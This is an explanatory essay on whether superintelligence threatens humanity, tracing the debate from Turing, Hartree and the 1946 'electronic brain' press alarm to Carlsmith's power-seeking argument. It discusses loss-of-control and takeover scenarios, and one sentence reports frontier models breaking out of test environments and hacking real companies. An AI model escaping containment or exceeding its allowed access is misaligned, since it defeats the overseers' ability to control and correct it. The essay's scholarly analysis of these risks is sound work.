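# Whether superintelligent machines are a near-term threat to humanity, and how the speculation of the 1940s shaped the debate

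## What the question asks

The question today is whether superintelligent machines could soon endanger humanity. These are hypothetical machines that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. In the 1940s, when the first electronic computers went into service, mathematicians, engineers and journalists began to ask whether computers might one day outdo people and take charge of them. The question drew wide press attention in September 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

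Well-informed people give opposite answers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argue in *The Problem* (2024) that if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he sees a greater danger in a few owners controlling AI, because AI will filter what everyone else reads and hears. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the question's underlying picture of AI as something like a separate species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet.

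Forecasts vary partly because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. With no past cases to count, people argue from analogy, theory and experiments on weaker systems, and they trust these to very different degrees. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the forecasts differ because the forecasters are clueless. She adds that some forecasts may be marketing, and that the executives who make the decisions carry less of the risk than the public does. Prospect's essay criticises the industry for setting the terms of the debate and journalists for treating its staff as the only experts. These are fair grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that the claim is false. Some of the disagreement also comes from people using the same words for different things.

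### Superintelligence, general intelligence and chess

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious or what it is made of, so the objection that a computer could never feel anything doesn't affect it.

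Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a system that matches capable humans across most intellectual work, though authors differ on how capable those humans are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates a weak AGI, about as good as the average person, from a full one that performs roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or above, and reserves superintelligence for feats beyond any group of people. Two forecasters who name different years for AGI may therefore expect the same progress and differ only in how they define the term. The border between AGI and superintelligence is also blurry. *From AGI to ASI* points out that current models already outperform people in many respects, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

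Superintelligence requires more than excellence at one task, which computers achieved decades ago. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic, and that the chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Wilks (2019), who criticised Bostrom's account in a lecture, sees such cases as the reason the definition has to mention many domains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table in which Morris and colleagues grade systems separately by performance and breadth. The chess program Stockfish has the highest grade for performance and the lowest for breadth.

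The chess program Stockfish fails Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since it can do nothing except play chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that it does not understand even chess better than all humans in every position. It still beats them, and the essay gives its rating as 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo system, a lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so Stockfish's lead of 818 points means odds of about 110 to 1. The essay concludes that a machine might lose to people in some fields and still defeat them in a struggle for control.

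That suggests a machine could be dangerous without meeting the definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), an analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy, accordingly uses a weaker condition. The systems it considers need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion. They must also make plans and understand what gaining power would allow them to do.

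A large organisation fails the definition for other reasons. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denies that it is an intellect, and in many fields it performs worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's later book, adds that organisations are slow compared with their members. If a shopper steals chewing gum, an employee can step in at once, but the company as a whole contributes only the thinking it did beforehand. People already live alongside organisations far more powerful than themselves, but Carlsmith thinks this offers limited reassurance about machines. Human abilities constrain a corporation and human values guide it, and neither is necessarily true of a group of machines.

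Some critics doubt that "smarter than us" has a clear meaning. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that abilities tend to rise together. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. A comparison can also be clear in extreme cases even when it is vague in close ones. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even if it is unclear whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one. This reply is enough to defend the comparison, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiment, which affects how much a superintelligence could accomplish, and how fast.

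### Three grades of harm

"Dangerous", like "intelligent", can mean many things. The mildest danger that matters here is a serious accident, in which a system does damage but people can still stop, correct or replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. It warns that AI agents, which act on their own, leave people less time to intervene. TVW mentions reports of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, breaking out of their test environments and hacking into real companies. Such an episode counts as an accident if people can still shut the system down afterwards.

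Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Carlsmith contrasts this with an accident at a nuclear plant. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, whereas a capable system with aims of its own might work against the people who want to stop it. Official texts define loss of control differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The summary of the International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A model that its developer could not steer for one afternoon might meet the European definition but would not meet the stricter one. *The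 Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that the field still lacks a common, clear definition, although California already requires developers to report such incidents.

People could lose control of machines even if no machine resisted them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could give up control deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

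The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith takes his definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Losing control of AI would not necessarily cause such a catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from cases in which it is impossible, and says that even the impossible cases could range from the marginalisation of humanity to extinction. An argument that humanity may be destroyed therefore has to show more than that people may lose control of AI.

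### Near-term and pressing

A danger is near-term here if it may arrive within about ten years. It is pressing if people should make sacrifices now to address it. A danger can be one without being the other, though people often confuse the two.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive does not by itself settle whether action is urgent. If a danger is thirty years away and the necessary preparation takes twenty-five, work has to begin within five years, and sooner if the estimate of thirty might be too long. A researcher who expects superintelligence only in the 2050s may therefore consistently want a large safety programme today. Conversely, a danger two years away is not urgent if nothing anyone could do in that time would change the outcome, or if the useful measures are cheap and quick enough to wait.

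### Five claims and a sixth

With these terms in place, the argument for danger comes down to five claims:

1. Machines can far surpass people in intellectual work.
2. This may happen soon.
3. The machines' aims may not be the aims that people intended.
4. The machines could take control and keep it.
5. The result would be catastrophic for humanity.

The five claims follow the form of Carlsmith's argument, which has six steps about the period to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of the danger. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, granted the earlier ones, gets about 33% for all five, while someone who gives each 50% gets about 3%. Moderate differences at each step produce a tenfold difference in the result, which explains some of the disagreement among informed people. Carlsmith warns that the probabilities are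 subjective, the claims are imprecise, and multi-step arguments have problems of their own.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Pinker questions whether machines can surpass people in any general sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step to machines taking control. Many authors support that step with the idea that power is useful for almost any aim, so machines with very different aims would all seek it. The paper argues that the leading defences of this idea do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument. The claim that the danger will come "soon" differs from the other steps because the argument for an eventual danger does not need it. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

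The claim that people should act now is a sixth claim, and it needs its own premises because the other five don't cover what people should do. Suppose that a measure costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss of size L. On a simple expected-value calculation, the measure is worth taking if d × L is greater than C. The probability of the catastrophe matters only because d cannot exceed it. If no available measure can reduce a 50% danger, d is zero and none of them is worth taking. A measure that halves a 1% danger lowers the probability by half a percentage point, which may justify a great deal when L is the future of humanity. Even then, acting now must also be better than acting later with more knowledge.

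Carlsmith does not discuss which interventions are available or how they compare with work on other problems. Some sceptics, TVW reports, fear that talk of doomsday draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, and that the resulting rules would favour large companies over small ones. A person can also accept the sixth claim while doubting the other five. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios of lost control only weakly plausible, but still recommends continued monitoring, a modest measure compared with halting development. The International AI Safety Report calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave their societies exposed if they wait for proof.

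### The machines of 1945 to 1951, and those of today

Early versions of several of these claims date from the first years of electronic computing, when the machines could do very little. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and showed to the press in February 1946, contained nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes and performed about 5,000 additions a second. Newspapers called it an electronic brain. Its operators had to set switches and plug in cables by hand for each new problem, which could take days.

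The stored-program computer removed that labour. It holds its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data. The processor fetches and carries out each instruction in turn, unless a result causes it to jump to another part of the program. A new task requires new instructions but no new wiring, so one machine can do the work of many. Because the instructions are numbers, a program can also alter them as it runs. This encouraged early speculation about learning machines, whose behaviour would change with experience as well as on their makers' orders.

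The mathematician John von Neumann described such a design in a report of June 1945. The first working example, a small experimental machine at the University of Manchester, ran its first program on 21 June 1948. It had room for 32 numbers or instructions, and took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 262,144. EDSAC, at Cambridge, followed in May 1949 and carried out about 650 instructions a second. In 1951 the manufacturer Ferranti delivered a commercial machine to Manchester, and that November Dietrich Prinz used it to run a chess program. The program solved problems in which one side can force mate in two moves, but it could not play a whole game.

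Today's AI models still run on stored-program computers, but programmers do not write out the rules for the models' behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin with a network of simple connected units and show it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the network's errors. They then train it further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The developers choose the examples and the rewards, but they have to test the model to find out what behaviour the training has produced.

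## Whether a machine can surpass its maker

Developers who have to test a finished model to find out how it behaves are in a position that Alan Turing described in 1950. Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, and after the war he asked what such a machine might learn. He answered in a 1947 lecture, a 1948 report and a 1950 paper. Only the paper was published in his lifetime, according to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*. Across the three texts, he argued in detail that a machine can go beyond what its maker put into it.

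### From pupil to child machine

*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), given to the London Mathematical Society, described the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. He said that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, and asked whether this always had to be so. He imagined a machine whose first instructions allowed it to change those instructions when there was good reason. After a long run, they might have changed beyond recognition, while the machine still produced the results its users wanted, by a much more efficient method that nobody had foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil whose own work has taken him well past his master's lessons. He thought people would then have to call the machine intelligent.

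He admitted that this did not get him very far. A machine that can alter its instructions has the means to learn, but most changes to a working program make it worse, so something has to select the changes that help. Turing took up this problem in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed as a schoolboy's essay.

The report describes networks of simple units that a builder connects more or less at random. At every tick of a clock, each unit receives a 0 or 1 from two others and sends out 0 if both were 1, and 1 otherwise. A handful of these units soon settles into a repeating cycle, but a large number can behave in very complicated ways. Turing then put a switch on each connection, which a trainer could use to block the signals or reverse them. By setting the switches, the trainer can make a random network do a particular job.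 Turing suspected that much of an infant's brain starts out unorganised in the same way, since English and French speakers differ in their training and not in how their brains are built.

Turing believed that a large enough network of this kind could do any job. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, points out that this is false for the switches Turing described, but that a small change to the design makes it true. Turing had only pencil and paper. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who knew nothing of his networks, simulated networks of up to 128 units on a computer and trained them to recognise simple patterns.

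In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing gave a practical reason for teaching a machine instead of writing out all its rules. He guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need up to a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand a day. At his pace, sixty people would need fifty years if they threw nothing away. He proposed to write a program for a child's mind, which he pictured as a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educate it. An experimenter would test how well one child machine learnt, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a cure. He added that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil.

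### Reward and punishment in a small machine

The education would rest partly on rewards and punishments, by which Turing meant only signals that make the machine more likely or less likely to repeat what it has just done. The machine does not have to feel anything. His 1948 report includes an example small enough to follow by hand.

At any moment the machine is in one of five numbered situations. In each, it performs an action and then moves to another situation. For each one, the maker has fixed the action and the two situations that may come next, but in three cases has left the choice between them open.

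| Situation | Action | Next situation | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 or 3 | training |
| 2 | B | 4 or 5 | training |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | training |
| 4 | A | 3 or 4 | the teacher's signal: 0 leads to 3, and 1 leads to 4 |

Situation 5 does not come up in this run. The first time the machine meets an open choice, it picks at random, records the result as a tentative entry, and follows that entry from then on. A punishment erases all the tentative entries, and a reward makes them all permanent.

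The machine starts in situation 3. It happens to pick 1 as the next situation, and then 3 again from 1. It is now stuck repeating B, A, B, A. After a few rounds, while the machine is in situation 1, the teacher punishes it and both entries disappear. The machine picks again, and this time it goes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4. The teacher's signal is 1, so the machine stays in situation 4 and repeats A. When the teacher changes the signal to 0, the machine moves to 3, where it has to choose again and picks 2. From there the pencilled entry takes it back to 4.

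Turing's own run stops at about this point. If the teacher now gives a reward, the three entries become permanent, and the machine has acquired a rule to repeat A while the signal is 1 and A, B, B while it is 0. The maker didn't write that rule, but left three choices open, which allowed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different finished machines. Chance, one punishment and one reward determined which one resulted. The maker could inspect all eight in advance, but each further open choice doubles the number, and 300 open choices allow more machines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

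Turing also trained a larger machine of this type on paper, with an added memory, until it could work as a general-purpose computer. He called his technique "perhaps a little disappointing". He first kept the machine under almost continuous punishment and watched thousands of its actions to work out its table of choices. Then he chose the table he wanted, and rewarded and punished the machine until it had that table. The experiment shows that training can install a behaviour, but the machine did not surpass Turing, because he already knew what behaviour he wanted.

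That evidence later came from games. In 2017 the London company DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no human games to study. After three days of playing against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its makers could not have played at that level or written down how to do so. A machine can therefore surpass its maker at a particular task, using methods its maker did not supply. It is harder to say how far this extends beyond games, because in a game a program can practise millions of times and always knows who won.

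### Doing only what we order

Turing's contemporaries doubted that a computer could surpass anyone. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computing pioneer, protested in *The Times* in November 1946 against the phrase "electronic brain". In a 1949 book he drew on Ada Lovelace's only scholarly paper, which *An Enchantress of Number?* dates to 1843. Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, quotes Hartree's conclusion that the designer and the operator must do all the thinking beforehand.

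Hartree also had political worries, and told a newspaper in 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, traces his quarrel with Turing to their different hopes for the computer. Hartree valued its speed of calculation, which would serve physics, logistics and warfare, while Turing was interested in its potential to outdo people intellectually. They were closer on the point of logic. Hartree accepted that somebody might one day build equipment that learns, and said only that the machines of the time did not seem to have this ability. Turing wrote in 1950 that he thoroughly agreed.

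Gonçalves thinks Hartree's challenge helped turn Turing towards machine learning, because he finds no mention of learning in Turing's work before November 1946. The dates are consistent with this, but they don't show what Turing would have done without Hartree.

Turing accepted that a computer carries out its instructions, but he denied that the people who wrote them must therefore know what it will do. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He had put a short program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from the answers what it would do with a number they had not tried. A program that changes through training is even harder to predict. Turing also denied that the maker deserves the credit for a machine's discoveries,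 comparing the maker to a teacher who is pleased when a pupil finds something new but does not claim the finding as his own.

Turing also considered whether a machine could produce more ideas than people put into it. He compared most minds to a small pile of uranium, in which a neutron from outside causes a brief disturbance that dies away. In a pile above a critical size, the disturbance grows, as a single idea grows into a whole theory in a few human minds. Turing asked whether someone could build a machine that would behave like the larger pile. He conceded that the comparison proved nothing, and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

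If computers did only what their makers foresaw, a machine could threaten people only through a human plan or a mistake in a known design. Lovelace's remark is no reassurance about a machine that learns, because its maker may have written every line of the learning program and still not know what the machine has learnt.

### Gödel's theorem and fair play

A second objection came from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a related limit for computers in 1936. Suppose a machine M is meant to take the description of any machine and answer correctly whether that machine will ever print "Yes". Another machine, D, can run M on D's own description and then do the opposite of what M predicts. D prints "Yes" if M answers no, and prints nothing if M answers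 yes. Either answer is wrong, so M must sometimes give a false answer or never answer.

Gonçalves reports that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used such theorems at a Manchester seminar in October 1949 to argue that people can solve problems that machines cannot. A mathematician who is stuck can look for a new method of proof, whereas a machine has to follow its rules.

Turing had answered this in his 1947 lecture by asking for "fair play" for machines. Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and their colleagues forgive them. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorem limits only machines that never give a wrong answer, so it does not apply to a machine that may guess and be wrong, as mathematicians do.

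In the 1948 report Turing illustrated this with the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose schoolteacher asked him to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss saw that the numbers rose in equal steps and at once wrote down 483. Turing imagined giving him another series in which a single term breaks the pattern. Gauss might apply the shortcut that had made him so quick and get the sum wrong, while a duller child who added the numbers one by one would get it right.

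Turing added in 1950 that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of such limits. He also argued that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another may be able to answer it. The argument has continued since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* describes the disagreement between the physicist Roger Penrose and the logician Martin Davis, who sides with Turing. Penrose believes that people see truths no formal system can prove, and that the brain must therefore do something no computer can.

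Even if Penrose is right that the brain does something uncomputable, that would offer little protection from dangerous machines. The statements a given machine cannot settle are unusual ones, constructed for that purpose from its own description, and failing to settle them would not stop it from designing a weapon or winning an argument. Penrose's view would matter for danger only if such practical work also required the brain's uncomputable process, and Gödel's theorem does not show that it does.

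### Sonnets, valves and hormones

On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

Turing replied in 1950 that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He argued that by the same standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, yet people politely assume that everyone does. He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet as a teacher would question a student, for example by asking why it chose a summer's day and not a winter's. If it kept giving good answers, he doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it as an easy contrivance. Turing did not claim to have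 explained consciousness, and he acknowledged that there was a mystery about it.

Jefferson's demand concerns whether machines think and feel. That question matters for how people ought to treat them, but has no bearing on whether they could do harm, because an opponent can outplan someone without feeling grief.

But another of Jefferson's arguments does bear on ability. He argued that sex hormones and emotion influence human thought and produce odd behaviour that no wiring diagram would explain. He said a mechanical tortoise might fool a visitor, but another tortoise would soon find it a disappointing mate. If emotion contributes to good judgement, a machine without anything like it might reason well about chess and badly about people. Only experiments that measure what the machine can do can settle that.

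### From equal to far superior

Turing wrote mostly about machines equalling people. He hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and the test he proposed in 1950 measures how closely a machine resembles a person. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In one sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply comes after half a minute and is wrong by 100. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away. The game can therefore show that a machine is as good as a person at conversation, but the machine has to hide any respect in which it is better.

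The argument that a machine can equal its maker rests on the universality of computers. With enough memory and the right program, any digital computer can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine that moves in definite steps. If the brain's relevant activity can be described in such steps, a computer could reproduce it too. Nobody has proved that it can be described this way, and Penrose denies it. People who accept it still need a further argument to show that a machine could surpass its maker, although The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook calls the surpassing of human abilities the logical consequence of Turing's position.

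The most direct argument is speed. Turing noted in 1950 that the parts of a computer most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves. If a program that matched a competent engineer at human pace could run a thousand times faster, it would do in one day the thinking that would take the engineer nearly three years. It would then be superior in any contest against time, even though no single thought was beyond the engineer. The added speed would not make the machine wiser and, as Pinker's point about experiment implies, would not shorten a year-long drug trial.

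Turing's writings also contain reasons for doubt. In 1947 he asked why anyone should expect a machine to add much to human knowledge when hardly any person does. The next year he wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. In his account, people spend about twenty years absorbing techniques from others and then perhaps make a very few discoveries of their own, so the search for new techniques is really carried out by the whole community. On this view, a machine that equals one person is a long way from surpassing humanity. It would need access to what the community knows, and probably many colleagues. Training on human writing now supplies the knowledge, and developers can run many copies of a model at once, but this doesn't guarantee that the copies would do good research together.

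### Whether "far superior" means anything

Some modern critics think that the idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake about intelligence. François Chollet, a software engineer known for his tests of machine reasoning, argued in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because every mind is adapted to particular problems, and the human mind is adapted to being human. He later illustrated this specialization with a route-finding problem. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

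LeCun makes a similar argument with numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into two groups. A brain that stores 10^15 binary digits, the highest estimate Turing mentioned, has only 2^(10^15) possible states, so it could learn only a tiny fraction of the possible sortings. LeCun concludes that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that it seems general to people because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve.

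No mind is good at everything. Mathematicians have shown that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning does better than any other. But most possible problems are patternless noise that nobody needs to solve, and the danger from a machine depends only on its ability in the few fields that confer power. If evolution fitted the human mind to a narrow range of tasks, mostly in small groups without writing, people are unlikely to be near the best possible performance in molecular biology. Specialisation is therefore a reason to doubt that a machine could be superior at everything conceivable, but not a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

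Superiority also doesn't require a single scale. A machine is far superior to people over a list of tasks if, on nearly all of them, it beats the best person at that task by a wide margin. Nobody has to add the scores together or decide how much one task is worth relative to another. Some comparisons, such as that of Stockfish with a person, will have no overall winner. Bostrom's definition already has this form, and so does Carlsmith's weaker condition, over a shorter list. This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine.

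The critics have a better argument on that point. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in 2021 against treating success at a narrow task as a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a body and a sense of self, so engineers may not be able to isolate a purely rational part and enlarge it. Jefferson had made a similar point about hormones. AlphaGo Zero partly supports her view, since its mastery of Go gave it no ability at anything else. But Mitchell describes how people acquire their abilities, and a machine may reach the same performance in another way, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Her warning applies most strongly to anyone who infers broad superiority from a few spectacular results. Such a claim needs evidence from each field it covers, including those where practice is slow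 and there is no clear measure of success.

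## Machines taking control: the alarm of 1946 to 1951

The British public first heard about electronic brains in 1946, because one machine had succeeded at one kind of calculation. ENIAC took four seconds to work out the path of a projectile, a problem that took a mathematician about ten days. Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South East Asia, quoted those figures in a speech that made the phrase "electronic brain" famous. Over the next five years newspapers asked whether such machines might come to rule people, and in 1951 Turing said that people should expect this if thinking machines were possible.

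### Mountbatten's speech

Mountbatten was a naval wireless specialist as well as an admiral. On 31 October 1946 he gave the presidential address at the anniversary dinner of the British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946), whose journal printed it in full. About 450 members and guests heard him at the Savoy Hotel in London, and the speech was also broadcast overseas.

He divided electronic inventions into those that save labour and those that save thought. The second kind already included calculating machines and a device for sorting fingerprints. He said the electronic brain would be the "most Wellsian development of all".

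At first he described something more modest than the name suggested. The back of the human brain, he said, looks after breathing, walking and balance, and leaves the front free to think. Engineers now considered it possible to build an electronic version of the semi-automatic part. It would receive information about the machinery it controlled and work out how to keep that machinery in line with people's general directions. He called this link "intelligent", and repeated the word for emphasis. But he also said that some machines already had a degree of memory, that designers wanted others to exercise choice and judgement, and that one could even be made to play a rather mediocre game of chess.

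Mountbatten's claim about chess came from Turing. Gonçalves (2023) reports in *Irony with a Point* that Mountbatten relied on information from the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing had suggested in a 1945 report that a machine could learn the game. Some of the most startling claims in the speech were therefore Turing's own expectations.

Mountbatten then described a memory machine the size of a large desk that would hold a library of millions of volumes. The idea came from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research.

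He then said that the industrial revolution had released its forces before people had the understanding and conscience to direct them, and warned that if this happened again, "only disaster can result". He proposed bringing scientists into planning, as he had done on his wartime staff.

In Mountbatten's account, the danger was that people would fail to govern a new source of power, not that machines would take control. The machines he described obeyed their orders, even at a distance. He was also unsure that people would make good use of the time the machines saved them, since they might spend it filling in football coupons.

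The story quickly reached New Zealand, where N.Z.P.A.'s *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), a news agency dispatch from London dated 1 November, described a device that would enormously expand the scope of the human brain.

### The scientists object

Hartree, whose argument that computers only follow instructions later drew a long reply from Turing, wrote to *The Times* within a week. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) records that the newspaper headed his letter "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory, backed Hartree in a letter dated 11 November. Darwin accepted that a very large part of the brain is an unconscious automatic machine, and thought that engineers might imitate that part but could aspire to nothing more. He also thought that the new machines would increase the need for human thought.

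Darwin's view on this point was close to the cautious half of Mountbatten's speech. They disagreed about choice and judgement, which Mountbatten expected machines to acquire and Darwin reserved for people. The scientists' objection also did not refute Mountbatten's warning, because people can misuse an obedient machine.

Three months later Turing, who worked for Darwin, publicly disagreed with him in his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. Turing divided the people who would work with his computer into masters, who would devise its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards. In time, he said, the calculator would take over both roles. Any technique that became routine could be turned into a table of instructions, and the machine could then do without the person who had practised it.

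In 1947, Turing warned that the experts he called "masters" might obstruct the machines to protect their own jobs. They might surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this reaction "a very real danger". Gonçalves reads the passage as a challenge to Darwin and Hartree, and possibly to some of the mathematicians in the room.

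### "The monster in control"

The English press mentioned Frankenstein as early as November 1946. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who writes on Turing, collected some of the fiercest language of the period. Newspapers warned that "the controlled monster" could soon become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs", and that humans might perish as victims of their own brain products.

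*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, also describes fears about work. Some newspapers expected thinking machines to make many essential people redundant and turn the rest into "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". When Turing's laboratory displayed a pilot model of his Automatic Computing Engine, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

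Neither Proudfoot nor the post names the newspapers quoted or dates the articles. Proudfoot places the alarm in the mid-1940s, while the post places it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The later dates fit the pilot model better, since it did not run a program until 1950. The quotations show what an editor was willing to print, but not how common such articles were or whether readers believed them.

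The comparison with the atom bomb is also weak evidence because the pilot model had only done some arithmetic, while people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The journalist described how the machine made him feel but didn't explain how it might hurt anyone.

Other reports were enthusiastic. The South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, a column of old news, recalls a 1947 story about EDSAC, then under construction at Cambridge. The story called it a "memory-monster" 25 times smarter than the best American machine, apparently because it could handle 500 ten-figure numbers and the American machine only 20. Maurice Wilkes, who led its construction, said it might even solve economic and philosophical problems too difficult for people. Both the hope and the fear came from wrongly treating a large memory and fast arithmetic as a measure of general intelligence.

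Some scientists were also uneasy. In 1948 William Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built mechanical tortoises, found "something sinister" in the new "mechanical monsters," according to Proudfoot.

### Turing in *The Times*

Turing joined the newspaper argument under his own name in June 1949. *The Times* had reported Jefferson's speech about machines and sonnets, and a reporter asked Turing for a reply. "This is only a foretaste of what is to come", Turing said. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

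Some readers saw a threat in Turing's remarks, though he had spoken only of equality between machines and humans. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, wrote to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He said even materialists would feel they had to guard against the machines' possible hostility, as the people do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also wanted readers to ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

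The *British Medical Journal* took the opposite view of the sonnet, and supposed that Turing had probably not meant it "to be taken too seriously". The mathematician Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm the debate in the same issue. He suggested starting with a smaller question, whether machines could imitate anything that deserves the name of thought, and looking for the answer within mathematics. The monk and the medical editors had read the same few sentences, and historians still disagree, much as they did, about how seriously to take Turing.

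That same year, the American actuary Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. It explained the new computers to general readers, and its last chapter discussed how society might control them. Like Mountbatten, Berkeley treated control as a task for human institutions.

### The fiction behind the fear

Trethowan could expect readers of *The Times* to know about Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Its narrator finds a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines after a learned author convinced them that machines were evolving and would one day displace humanity. Butler had first tried out the idea in an 1863 essay, "Darwin among the Machines".

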